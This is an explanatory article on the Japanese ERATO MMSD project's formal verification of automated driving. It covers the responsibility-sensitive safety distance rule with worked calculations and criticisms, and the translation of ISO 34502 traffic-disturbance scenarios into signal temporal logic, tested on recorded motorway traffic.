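# Formal verification of automated driving with learned components in Japan's ERATO MMSD project

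## The project and the problem it set out to solve

ERATO MMSD (Metamathematics for Systems Design) was a Japanese research project on the safety of computer-controlled machines, especially automated cars. The computer scientist Ichiro Hasuo led it at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo from October 2016 to March 2025. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a government funding body, paid for it through its ERATO (Exploratory Research for Advanced Technology) grant scheme.

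The project started from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Computer scientists had developed such proofs for software, and Hasuo's team wanted to extend them to products that combine software with moving parts. Automated cars make this difficult because they operate among human drivers and because many contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that people wrote.

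### The parts of an automated driving system

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perceives, plans and controls in place of a driver. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and other sensors into an estimate of the surroundings, including the lanes and the positions and speeds of other vehicles. Planning uses that estimate to choose a path and a speed. Control converts the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times a second.

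ISO 34502, an international standard for assessing automated vehicles, uses the same division but calls planning "decision". The standard grew out of work by Japan's carmakers. NII's *Mathematical Formulation of ISO 34502 Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2024) explains that the standard builds its list of hazards from what can go wrong at each stage. If another car cuts in ahead, for example, the perception software may misjudge the gap, the planner may plan to brake too late, or the brakes may deliver less force than the controller commanded. Any of these can lead to a collision, and each needs a different kind of check.

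Learned components are most common in perception, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every light and from every angle. Practice varies in the stages after perception. Engineers have long used classical control theory to make a car follow a given path accurately. Toshimitsu Ushio, a control theorist at Osaka University who led the project's site there, said in NII Today's *Extending Formal Methods to Manufacturing* (2017) that machine learning could help choose motions that passengers find comfortable. Some developers now train a single network to go from camera images to a planned path, with no clean boundary between perception and planning.

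### Proof, testing and accident statistics

Formal verification is the attempt to prove that every possible behaviour of a system's mathematical model M satisfies a mathematically stated requirement φ, written M ⊨ φ. If the requirement does not hold, the attempt may produce a counterexample, a specific behaviour of M that violates φ.

A simple example is a model of a car braking towards a wall, with speed v, constant deceleration b and distance d to the wall. The requirement is that the car never touches the wall. The car stops after v²/(2b) metres, so it meets the requirement whenever d is greater than v²/(2b). This one line of algebra covers infinitely many combinations of speed, deceleration and distance, whereas a test at 20 metres per second with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared shows only that the car stops in 40 metres in that case. On ice, the brakes may not deliver the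 deceleration b, and then the theorem still holds for the model but no longer describes the car.

Engineers had already used formal methods, which include verification, on important systems. Fuyuki Ishikawa, who led one of the project's groups, cited French underground trains and the second generation of FeliCa, the technology behind mobile-phone payments in Japan, as examples in NII Today. For FeliCa, the benefit came from writing the specification in a language with fixed meanings, so that developers inside and outside the company read it the same way.

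Carmakers mostly rely on other evidence, such as tests in which engineers run the car, or a simulation of it, through chosen situations and look for failures. Tests can prove that a fault exists, but they can't show what happens in situations nobody tried. Even one manoeuvre can involve a very large number of situations. NII's *Automated Technique to Discover Automatically Simulation Configurations for Behaviors Hard to Test* (2021) reports that in a simulated right turn at an intersection, strong acceleration combined with heavy steering appeared only when other cars entered the intersection at very specific moments. Random simulation rarely produces this timing.

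Accident statistics count crashes over the distance a fleet has driven. If a fleet covers one million kilometres without a serious crash, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three per million kilometres, because a fleet with that rate would still have a 5% chance of no serious crash in a million kilometres. Halving the bound takes twice the distance without a serious crash. After each software change, it is also unclear whether the earlier kilometres still count.

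Hasuo's team also complained that both methods explain too little. In NII's *自動運転車の安全性に数学的証明を与える新手法を開発* (2022), a press release on the project's main theoretical result, the researchers argued that tests and statistics leave people asking why the evidence is enough and whether it will persuade the public. They considered a proof the ultimate form of guarantee because it is strong and anyone can follow its steps. That is a fair description of the reasoning from model to conclusion, but it does not address whether the model matches the car, as the icy road shows. Statistics have an advantage here because crashes on real roads reflect every weakness of the actual car, including those that no one thought to model.

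### The modelling problem

Proving something about a car requires a mathematical definition of the car. JST's *自動運転車の安全性の数学的証明に挑戦* (2024), a magazine feature on the project, describes two difficulties with this. Some elements cannot be defined mathematically, such as parts whose behaviour is not described by program text, or the behaviour of other people on the road. In addition, a model of the onboard computers, drivetrain, road layout and surrounding traffic would be too big to analyse, even if someone managed to write it.

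Combining software with physics adds a theoretical obstacle. Researchers often model such machines as hybrid automata, which switch between modes and follow a different differential equation in each. No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach a given state, such as one where two cars overlap. ERATO MMSD acknowledged this on its website and added that exhaustive search does not work for anything as complex as a car. People can instead write proofs by hand with the help of a computer, but for most industrial products the labour would cost too much.

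Learned components add to the problem. A trained network is an exact arithmetic formula, but it may contain millions of numbers, none with a meaning an engineer could use in an argument. Perception also lacks a precise requirement, because nobody has mathematically defined which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. NII's *数学からソフトウェア,そしてものづくりへ* (2020), a poster from the project, states that formal methods fit poorly with statistical machine learning because they assume a "white-box" model, one whose inner workings are fully understood, and leave little room for uncertainty.

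The project originally planned to use modern mathematics to generalise existing verification methods for white-box models, according to JST's *ERATO 蓮尾メタ数理システムデザインプロジェクト中間評価概要書*, the first interim evaluation by an outside panel. The researchers found that this would cover only a limited part of the machines they cared about. They added a second theme, the assurance of systems with uncertainty, and made automated driving central to their work.

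The researchers worked around the missing model by reversing the usual direction of proof. Conventional verification works from the bottom up, proving facts about each part and combining them until they imply that the whole is safe. This fails if one part is a black box, which engineers can run and observe but whose inner workings they cannot use in the proof. JST's *HASUO Metamathematics for Systems Design* describes the alternative as a "top-down" use of logic, which starts from the safety goal and breaks it into smaller assumptions that people can more easily state, check and enforce. For a car, one such assumption might be that it always keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead. The proof is the same whether a neural network or a hand-written program keeps that distance.

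Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is an existing method from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes it as a set of mathematical rules, with a theorem guaranteeing that a car that obeys them avoids collisions. Someone still has to show that the real car obeys the rules, and that the assumptions about other road users hold often enough for the guarantee to matter.

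### Funding, organisation and partners

The ERATO scheme accepts only two to four projects a year from all scientific fields, according to Hasuo's open-day slides, *ERATO MMSDプロジェクト紹介* (2019). Hasuo wrote that his own project had about 50 people. More than half of the roughly 15 researchers it employed came from abroad.

The word "metamathematics" in the name refers to the mathematical study of mathematics. The researchers initially wanted a general theory of how to extend a software verification technique T to a new concern e, such as continuous motion or probability, to produce a technique T(e), so that techniques would not have to be adapted one at a time. They hoped to express this theory in category theory, an abstract language for mathematical structures in which Hasuo had long worked. This aim influenced the driving research less than the name suggests. The evaluation panel found it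 hard to see which results drew on the metamathematics, and JST later noted that the driving work makes no direct use of category theory, although many category theorists took part in it.

Four groups shared the work at the outset:

| Group | Leader | Main base | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Metatheoretical Integration | Shin-ya Katsumata | NII, Tokyo | General theory of how to extend verification techniques |
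| 1, Heterogeneous Formal Methods | Ichiro Hasuo | NII, with a site at Osaka University | The extensions themselves, together with control theorists |
| 2, Formal Methods in Industry | Krzysztof Czarnecki | University of Waterloo, Canada | Trials on automated driving, and new problems for the other groups |
| 3, Formal Methods and Intelligence | Fuyuki Ishikawa | NII, Tokyo | Combination with machine learning and engineers' know-how |

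The University of Waterloo was part of the plan from early on, and a formal joint research agreement followed in 2018. Waterloo's *New research agreement advances engineering of safe automotive software* (2018) describes a five-year agreement worth $1.4 million. The partners could try out their methods on Waterloo's research car, Autonomoose, which ran driving software that Czarnecki's team had developed. The cooperation later shrank as the partners' interests diverged. By the time of JST's second interim evaluation, *ERATO蓮尾メタ数理システムデザインプロジェクト中間評価②概要書*, the Canadian researchers had turned towards the safety of AI-based perception.

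The project was due to end in March 2022, but JST extended it to March 2025. JST reserves such extensions, of up to three years, for projects that the host institution has supported and intends to continue with its own resources. NII set up a research centre to continue the work. The researchers regrouped around the theory group, a new group on reliable software systems and a team for industrial use. The panel counted 325 papers by the second evaluation, 108 of them at highly ranked conferences, and awarded the grade A+. It was more reserved about use in society, which it said would depend on future work on standards.

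The project was also designed to involve industry. In 2017 Hasuo aimed for at least five concrete improvements in real manufacturing, but had not yet decided which companies would take part. The carmaker Mazda became the closest partner in the driving research. It supplied a path-planning program for experiments and worked with the project on safety rules for complex manoeuvres. Mitsubishi Electric proposed ISO 34502, which describes hazardous situations only in English, as a case study in writing requirements as formulas. Outside driving, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries collaborated on the design of gas turbine controllers, as NII's *New method for automatic and efficient discovery of reliable gas turbine system* (2021) describes.

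### What the Mazda planner was

Much of the project's experimental evidence comes from the Mazda program. *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner* (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a path planner that lists possible paths, scores each with a weighted cost function and takes the path with the lowest cost. The weights set the relative importance of considerations such as comfort and safety, so different weights produce different driving.

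This planner is a conventional algorithm, not a neural network trained on data. It was also a research prototype, and NII states that its quality has no bearing on the quality of Mazda's products. The experiments used it as an example of a black box. The researchers gave it traffic situations and observed what it did, and they could do the same with a learned planner. However, some of the experiments also changed the planner's cost weights, and a neural network has no comparably small set of meaningful settings. Only experiments on a learned planner can therefore show how well the same search would work on one.

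Some of the project's work on learned components examined neural-network controllers directly, and some dealt with errors in a car's perception. The top-down arguments also cover learned controllers, because they require no knowledge of the controller. Related Japanese projects focused more on machine learning. Ishikawa led eAI, on the reliability of systems that use deep learning, and Kohei Suenaga of Kyoto University led CyPhAI, on formal design methods for physical systems that contain AI.

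### The order of the work

Assuring an automated vehicle begins with a safety rule precise enough to prove, such as a minimum distance to the car in front. Engineers must then express hazardous traffic situations as formulas that a computer can check. They can use these to search automatically for inputs that make a system break its requirement, first on benchmark models and then on an industrial planner like Mazda's. They can also look for faults in neural-network controllers and repair them. These searches cannot rule out faults, so the next step is proof. Engineers need to prove the safety of whole manoeuvres such as an emergency stop on the shoulder, a guard that takes over when an unverified controller is about to enter an unsafe state, and driving decisions based on imperfect perception. An authority then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to allow the vehicle on the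 road. The last question is how much of the method still works for AI systems that have no fixed task or environment.

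## A distance rule that can be proved safe

Careful drivers leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes hard. RSS turns this habit into a formula and a theorem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the tort-law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted an interpretation that matches how people judge careful driving, can be verified by engineers, and does not make a car so defensive that it blocks traffic. They did not think test mileage could establish safety instead, since they estimated that a fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles to support a claim of one fatality per billion hours.

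### From principles to rules

RSS starts from five principles of responsible driving:

1. Do not run into the car ahead.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, even if it is legally yours.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

These principles are too loose for a proof. In 2022 Hasuo restated the method in terms from software verification and separated the principles from what he called RSS rules. Each rule covers one scenario, such as following another car in a single lane.

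An RSS rule is a pair (C, P). The condition C depends only on current quantities, such as positions and speeds, so the car can check it at any moment instead of having to predict whether there will be a crash. The proper response P is a way of controlling the car, typically until it has stopped. Hasuo compares C to a precondition in program logic, a statement that must be true when a program starts for the program to work correctly.

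Every rule must meet a safety requirement and a responsibility requirement. Safety requires that no collision follows if the car starts P at any moment when C is true. Responsibility requires that the car respects the five principles while it carries out P, because other road users rely on that when they plan their own movements. Mathematicians can prove the safety requirement once C and P are precise, but they can only argue informally for the responsibility requirement as long as the principles are in ordinary language. For car-following, principles 1 and 5 follow from the safety theorem, and the other three concern situations that do not arise in a single lane.

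### The following distance

In the car-following scenario, the subject vehicle drives behind one other vehicle in the same direction. The rule allows for a worst case in which the front vehicle suddenly brakes to a standstill. The subject vehicle accelerates during its reaction time, then brakes comfortably until it stops.

Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the response time and a the rear car's greatest acceleration. The rear car brakes at a rate of b, and the front car brakes at no more than B. The condition C is that the gap between the cars is greater than

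d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)).

Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. With both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the terms come to:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r ρ | Distance the rear car covers at its starting speed before it reacts | 6.0 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance because it accelerates during that time | 0.1 m |
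| (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) | Its braking distance from the new speed of 20.6 m/s | 53.0 m |
| − v_f²/(2B) | Distance the front car still covers before it stops | −25.0 m |

The required gap is therefore about 34.1 metres. Most of it comes from the difference between the two cars' braking rates. If the rear car also braked at 8 metres per second squared, 7.6 metres would be enough. The proper response P is to brake at b after a delay of at most ρ. Mobileye calls b the minimum braking rate, since the rear car must brake at least this hard, while Hasuo calls the same number the maximum comfortable rate.

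### Why the formula is enough

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out an earlier collision. It does this using the rear car's speed relative to the front car's, which rises during the response time as the rear car speeds up and the front car slows down. Both cars then brake, but the rear car brakes more weakly, so its relative speed keeps rising until one of them stops. The rear car can therefore go from being slower than the front car to being faster, but it cannot become slower again before it stops.

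Three starting speeds for the rear car show the possible patterns, with the front car at 20 metres per second each time:

- At 20 metres per second, the rear car is faster from the moment the front car brakes. The gap shrinks throughout and is smallest when the rear car stops.
- At 10 metres per second, the rear car starts slower, so the gap first grows. After about two seconds the rear car becomes the faster one and the gap shrinks. It is smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo's proof counts two cases of this kind.
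- At 5 metres per second, the rear car stops after 1.7 seconds, while the front car is still rolling. The gap only grows, so it is smallest at the start.

In every case, it is enough to check the gap at the start and when the rear car stops. Condition C guarantees that both gaps are positive, so no collision occurs in between.

This argument needs b to be smaller than B. Suppose instead that the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and brakes at only 4. The formula then gives 17.6 metres. With a gap of 18 metres, the rear car would hit the front car after about 2.1 seconds, while still moving 4.6 metres per second faster, even though their calculated stopping points are 0.4 metres apart. The cars would have needed a gap of 20.7 metres, because the distance between them shrinks until their speeds match,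 which happens before they stop.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast identified this problem in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) and added a second formula. It calculates how much the gap shrinks before the two cars reach the same speed, and the required gap is the larger of the two formulas' results. The original theorem is still correct because it assumes that b is smaller than B. The problem arises when someone sets b larger than B, for example to shorten the gap behind a lorry with weak brakes.

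The proof so far covers one emergency. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended it to a whole journey by induction. A journey starts with a safe gap. If the gap later becomes too small, the car begins its proper response at the first moment this happens. No collision can occur before the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe. The same reasoning then applies to the next emergency.

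Hasuo noted in 2022 that the RSS proofs were still written for human readers, who can miss mistakes in complicated scenarios. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expressed RSS in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that include continuous motion, and used it to state when RSS is correct and when it is optimal.

### What each car assumes about the others

The theorem also requires that the front car brake no harder than B. Hasuo excludes freak events, such as a comet that stops the front car instantly. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the vehicles around it all close in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that a car that had to avoid every such position could never leave the car park.

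RSS deals with this through a mutual contract, under which each car must respect the five principles and may assume that the others do too. If everyone complies, there are no collisions, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". On a real road some drivers will not comply, and the theorem does not cover what happens then. NII Today's *Mathematically Verifying the Safety of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) calls the result a conditional safety proof and adds that it cannot prevent all accidents.

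The 2017 paper on Mobileye's rules defines safe distances for oncoming cars, sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians, so the magazine's description of the rules as limited to rear-end collisions in one direction is also too narrow. Two cars side by side, for instance, are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. If their sideways distance was safe until a moment ago, the proper response is to stop drifting towards each other.

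RSS needs further assumptions for hidden road users. If drivers pulling out from behind a building had to allow for a car coming at any speed, they would never pull out. RSS therefore sets an assumed upper limit on the speed of hidden vehicles and requires the automated car to approach slowly enough to be safe if they keep to that limit.

### Three uses for the rules

Liability was one of the first applications. If cars cannot collide while everyone follows the rules, any collision means that someone broke them, and recorded positions and speeds can help show who. The embedded-systems researcher Hiroaki Takada told NII Today that this sounded like a traffic law written in mathematics. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) reports that Mobileye went through 37 crash types from the US road safety agency, which cover 99.4% of some six million crashes, and found no case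 in which RSS assigned blame differently from common sense. However, Mobileye was judging its own model, and common sense is not a precise standard.

Mobileye and other researchers have found harder cases. In one, a car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, which the car behind then hits. Mobileye accepts in its 2017 paper that nobody is clearly responsible, because the following driver could reasonably assume that the car ahead was keeping its distance, and the car that swerved was not in the crash. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a car may help other road users by departing from its proper response, which RSS would still count as a breach. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check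 on who caused a simulated crash. Its main reference is a model in which the driver brakes gradually as the risk rises, because this resembles real braking more than a switch between safe and unsafe does.

The formula can also serve as a safety metric, with the score being the actual gap minus the required one. When both cars travel at 20 metres per second, a gap of 40 metres scores +5.9 and a gap of 30 metres scores −4.1. The more common time-to-collision measure would not distinguish these cases, because two cars at the same speed are not on course to collide. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) sorts scenarios into safe and dangerous in a similar way, for driving functions that run on computers outside the car.

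For learned components, RSS rules are most useful as a contract that a black-box controller must meet. Under Hasuo's definition, a car's movement complies with a list of RSS rules if, at every moment, either the condition of at least one rule is true or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition was true. He proves that a compliant car never collides if other road users behave as assumed. The definition refers only to how the car moves, so it applies whatever controls the car.

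It is very hard to prove directly that a planner complies with the rules when it relies heavily on optimisation and machine learning. The list of rules must also cover every situation the car meets, and Hasuo told NII Today that a fixed route or an expressway would probably involve hundreds of scenarios. He therefore recommends enforcing the rules during the drive, with a switch that hands control to a simple controller when a condition is about to fail.

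### Published criticisms

The theorem holds for any parameters that satisfy its assumptions, but how well it fits real traffic depends on their values. If B is too low, real cars will brake harder than the rule allows for. If B is unlimited, the rear car must treat every moving car as if it were standing still, and the gap in the example rises from 34.1 to 59.1 metres. With B unchanged, a response time of one second instead of 0.3 would raise the gap to 56.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set reasonable values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library of RSS rules, describes its values as suggestions open for discussion. Measurements of human driving have not settled the values either. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), calibration studies found that values matching average drivers may be too risky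 in bad conditions and needlessly cautious in good ones.

Critics also worry that RSS gaps are too long for ordinary traffic. The 34.1-metre gap in the example takes 1.7 seconds to drive, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves observe that motorway drivers often keep much less than 1.5 seconds. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* argues that an exact boundary makes cars more assertive, since they can make manoeuvres that an overcautious AI planner would reject. This may well be true in comparison with such planners, but it does not shorten the required gap.

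*Vision Zero* (2019), also from Mobileye, extends the guarantees to any braking pattern, including one that builds up smoothly. This addresses complaints about harsh braking better than complaints about long gaps, because braking gently at first uses up distance. Hasuo points to a more direct remedy for long gaps, an extension that lets the car swerve as well as brake, so it can safely drive closer. The project's goal-aware rules address a related problem, in which a car stays safe but drives too cautiously to reach its goal.

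The most serious practical objection is that roads and vehicles vary. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why a car may brake less well than expected, including hot or wet brakes, worn tyres, slopes and bends. The car in front may brake better than expected because its owner has fitted new brakes or tyres. Even two cars on the same stretch of snowy road can brake differently if one has its wheels in the cleared tracks and the other is on ice. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second with a response time of half a second, Koopman and colleagues calculated a required gap of 40.5 metres when both have good grip. If the rear car is on ice and the front car is not, the gap rises to 695 metres, which would be unacceptably long on a dry summer road.

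Their solution is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, such as flat dry road or an icy hill. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case in each region, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. This allows short gaps on good roads, but the guarantee depends on the car picking the right region, and Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of that choice to future work. Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time, funded their research and employed one of them. More recently, *VLM-CASE* proposed using a vision-language model, an AI system that processes images and text, to adapt the safety limits to the surroundings. The guarantee would then depend on a learned component again. Handling errors in measured positions and speeds requires separate methods.

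Another common objection is that RSS protects manufacturers from blame more than it protects people from irresponsible drivers. Shashua called this a misunderstanding. Under RSS, a car with a green light must not hit a vehicle blocking the junction, and a car may cross a solid line to escape a collision. But it must not cause a second crash to avoid the first, even if the second looks less severe.

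Suppose the front car brakes at 10 instead of 8 metres per second squared and stops in 20 metres. A rear car that started 34.1 metres behind would hit it if it braked only comfortably. The fifth principle obliges the rear car to brake harder, and at 8 metres per second squared it stops with more than 20 metres to spare. If a reckless driver makes a collision unavoidable, RSS can only help to establish who was at fault.

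In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) translated some of the RSS principles into a formal logic of obligations, but considered the fourth and fifth too vague to translate. They also criticised RSS for considering other vehicles one at a time. A car checks its distance to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit, but has no duty to prevent crashes between two other cars. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas concluded that RSS effectively permits a car to help cause such a crash, for example by braking repeatedly.

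The 2017 paper contains a partial reply. It defines hidden road users and evasive manoeuvres mathematically, so the fourth and fifth principles are less vague there than in the one-line versions. It also explains the choice of separate checks. If a car had to speed up for someone approaching from behind and brake for someone ahead, its duties could contradict each other, and it would have to consider all vehicles together, which would take much more computation. When everyone complies, the separate checks are enough, because a driver who keeps the proper distance can cope with repeated braking ahead. The objection therefore matters most on roads where some drivers follow too closely, and automated cars will have to use such roads.

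## Writing hazardous traffic scenarios as formulas

An RSS rule covers a single scenario, so engineers need a list of scenarios with a precise description of each. ISO 34502 provides a list, but the descriptions are in English. NII points out that a phrase such as "forcible lane change" has several reasonable interpretations, and that a programmer has to write new software for every scenario before a computer can find it in a driving log. If each scenario is a formula in a language with fixed meanings, one program can search for all of them.

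Researchers from Hasuo's project and Mitsubishi Electric translated part of the list into such a language, signal temporal logic (STL), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Mansion and colleagues, 2024). They intended the formulas for monitoring, where software searches a driving log for stretches that match a scenario, and for scenario-based testing, where it searches for a traffic situation in which a given planner ends up in the scenario.

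### Formulas about time

Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in 2004 to describe how measured quantities change over time. Each quantity, such as a car's speed v or the gap d to the car in front, is a signal, which has a value at every moment. The simplest formulas compare a signal with a number. Longer ones combine these comparisons using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and three temporal operators: G for always, F for eventually and U for until. Square brackets after a temporal operator give a time window in seconds, counted from the time T at which the formula is evaluated. Without brackets, the window has no end.

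| Formula | True at time T if |
|---|---|
| G[2,3] (v > 5) | the speed stays above 5 from T+2 to T+3 |
| F[0,9] (d ≤ 10) | the gap is 10 metres or less at some moment in the next 9 seconds |
| F[0,9] G[0,1] (d ≤ 10) | within 9 seconds, the gap drops to 10 metres or less and stays there for a full second |
| G (d ≤ 10 → F[0,3] (d > 10)) | whenever the gap is 10 metres or less, it exceeds 10 metres again within 3 seconds |
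| (v > 5) U (d ≤ 10) | the gap reaches 10 metres or less at some point, and the speed stays above 5 until then |

Suppose the gap starts at 30 metres, shrinks by 4 metres per second for six seconds and then stays at 6 metres. It reaches 10 metres after five seconds, so the second and third formulas are true. The fourth is false because the gap never widens.

The until formula φ U ψ is true at T if ψ is true at some moment T′, either T itself or later, and φ is true at every moment from T up to but not including T′. If ψ is already true at T, φ need not be true at any moment, so the formula is true whatever φ is.

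Earlier researchers had used temporal logic for traffic rules. Those formulas rely mostly on "always", because drivers must obey a rule all the time. A disturbance is an event, so its formula relies on "eventually" and "until".

### The 24 traffic disturbances

ISO 34502 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) applies only to limited-access highways. It defines a critical scenario as one with at least one risk factor, meaning a condition that makes harm more likely or more severe. In a hazardous scenario, harm occurs unless something other than the automated driving system prevents it. NII's press release calls the 24 traffic disturbances hazardous, but by the standard's definitions they are critical scenarios, in which a capable system should avoid harm.

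The standard analyses traffic rather than the construction of a particular car, so engineers can reuse the list for any car, whether or not its planner is a neural network. It accounts for general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but not for the weaknesses of a particular machine-learning algorithm. Engineers need a separate method to find out which objects a car's perception network tends to misclassify.

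The standard's 24 traffic disturbance scenarios combine three road types, two behaviours of the subject vehicle and four behaviours of another vehicle. The road is a main roadway, a merge zone or a departure zone. The subject vehicle keeps its lane or changes lane. The other vehicle cuts in, cuts out, comes up too fast from behind or drives too slowly in front. The standard calls the last two "acceleration" and "deceleration", but explains that these terms refer to differences in speed. Scenarios 1 to 8 take place on the main roadway, 9 to 16 in merge zones and 17 to 24 in departure zones.

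### Building the cut-in formula

Reimann and colleagues use one template for all 24 scenarios:

scenario = safe at first ∧ road sector ∧ disturbance

The disturbance consists of an initial condition, the subject vehicle's behaviour and the other vehicle's behaviour. In Scenario 1, the other vehicle cuts in ahead of the subject vehicle, which keeps its lane. The three parts for this scenario are as follows.

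**Danger.** Two vehicles violate the RSS distance if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Danger is a violation that lasts at least m seconds:

danger = G[0,m] violation

**Safe at first.** There is no violation for the first 0.6 seconds:

safe at first = G[0,0.6] ¬violation

**Road sector and initial condition.** Both vehicles are on the main roadway. Scenario 1 has no further initial condition.

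**Subject vehicle.** It stays in its lane L until danger arises:

(subject vehicle in L) U danger

**Other vehicle.** It starts outside the subject vehicle's lane. At some later moment there is danger, and at that moment or at most m seconds afterwards both vehicles are in L with the other vehicle ahead:

cut-in = ¬same lane ∧ F (danger ∧ F[0,m] (same lane ∧ other vehicle ahead))

A vehicle counts as being in a lane if any part of it is in that lane, so a car changing lanes is briefly in both. The user has to supply L separately because standard STL cannot store "the lane in which the car started" and refer to it later.

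In one example, the subject vehicle drives at 30 metres per second, and the other vehicle is in the next lane, 45 metres ahead, at 25 metres per second. With the study's parameters the required lengthwise gap is 71 metres, so the cars are too close lengthwise. The situation is still safe at first because they are 2 metres apart sideways, and cars that are not drifting need only 1.1 metres. After two seconds the other vehicle starts to move across at 1 metre per second. This raises the required sideways gap to 2.6 metres, so both gaps are now too small and danger begins. A second later the other vehicle crosses the line 30 metres ahead of the subject vehicle, which makes the whole formula true.

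The formula is also looser than Reimann and colleagues intended. They wanted the lane change to finish at the moment of danger or shortly afterwards, so that it would be the cause of the danger. But the formula only requires the two vehicles to share a lane at that point, and they may have shared it for some time. A car that moves across with plenty of room and brakes hard ten seconds later also counts as a cut-in. Such cases are probably rare in recordings of short stretches of road, but a longer log would contain more.

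### Calibrating danger

The team set the response time to 0.6 seconds and the rear car's maximum acceleration to 5 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the front car at up to 8. The team chose 6 so that the result would resemble the German rule of thumb *halber Tacho* ("half the speedometer"), under which the safe gap in metres is half the speed in kilometres per hour.

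The RSS distance and the rule of thumb agree closely at motorway speeds. If both cars travel at v metres per second, the RSS formula with these values simplifies to 1.1v + v²/48 + 1.65. At 100 km/h this gives 48 metres, against 50 under the rule of thumb. At 130 km/h it gives 69 metres against 65, and at 50 km/h it gives 21 against 25.

"Danger" in the study therefore means roughly that a driver is closer than the rule-of-thumb distance. Many drivers do this every day without incident, so a match is not evidence of a near-crash.

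### Results on recorded traffic

The researchers tested the formulas on highD, a dataset of vehicle movements that drones recorded above German motorways. They left out lorries, which brake differently. They found 99,656 pairs of cars that violated the RSS distance at some point, and kept the 32,398 traces in which the cars were safe for at least 0.6 seconds before the danger. For the main results they set m to zero, so even a momentary violation counted.

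Only seven of the 24 scenarios could be tested. The recordings show no merge or departure zones, which rules out Scenarios 9 to 24. The software also could not yet handle the three vehicles in Scenario 2, where the car directly ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one.

| No. | Subject vehicle | Other vehicle | Matches, literal reading | Matches, relaxed reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps lane | Cuts in | 4,091 | 9,364 |
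| 3 | Keeps lane | Too fast behind | 21,941 | 27,652 |
| 4 | Keeps lane | Too slow in front | 21,941 | 26,008 |
| 5 | Changes lane | Cuts in | 291 | 378 |
| 6 | Changes lane | Cuts out | 218 | 218 |
| 7 | Changes lane | Too fast behind | 3,188 | 4,362 |
| 8 | Changes lane | Too slow in front | 924 | 969 |
| | | At least one scenario | 24,038 (74.2%) | 31,139 (96.1%) |

A trace can match several scenarios, so the rows add up to more than the totals. The literal counts for Scenarios 3 and 4 are identical, probably because each pair of cars appears twice, once with each car as the subject vehicle. When one car comes up fast behind another, the rear car also has a slow car ahead of it.

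The literal reading follows the wording of the standard and misses a quarter of the traces. One reason is that it treats deceleration as a difference in speed. It requires the front car to be slower than the subject vehicle at every moment until danger arises, so it misses cases where the front car starts out faster and then brakes sharply. When the researchers also accepted actual braking and accelerating, recall (the share of traces that match at least one formula) rose to 93.5%. They then relaxed the requirements on which car is ahead, and recall rose to 96.1%. Changing m, the required duration of danger, made little difference. With m at 0.6 seconds, the relaxed formulas matched 96.8% of 28,881 traces.

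These percentages measure how completely the standard's list covers one definition of danger. The ground truth consists of every trace in which an RSS violation follows a safe period, and no human observer judged whether a trace was dangerous. Precision, the share of matches that are correct, must be 100% because every scenario formula includes both the safe period and the later danger. Recall falls to about 25% when measured against all pairs that were ever too close, because many pairs were already too close when the drone's camera first recorded them.

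Reimann and colleagues also compared their counts with two earlier studies of the same recordings, by Schneider and colleagues (2020) and Zlocki and colleagues (2022):

| Study | Measure of danger | Cut-ins | Decelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | Less than 4 seconds to collision | 144 | 22 |
| Schneider and colleagues | Less than 2 seconds behind the front car | 7,219 | 112 |
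| Zlocki and colleagues | None | 1,017 | 26,846 |
| Reimann and colleagues, literal | RSS distance | 4,091 | 21,941 |
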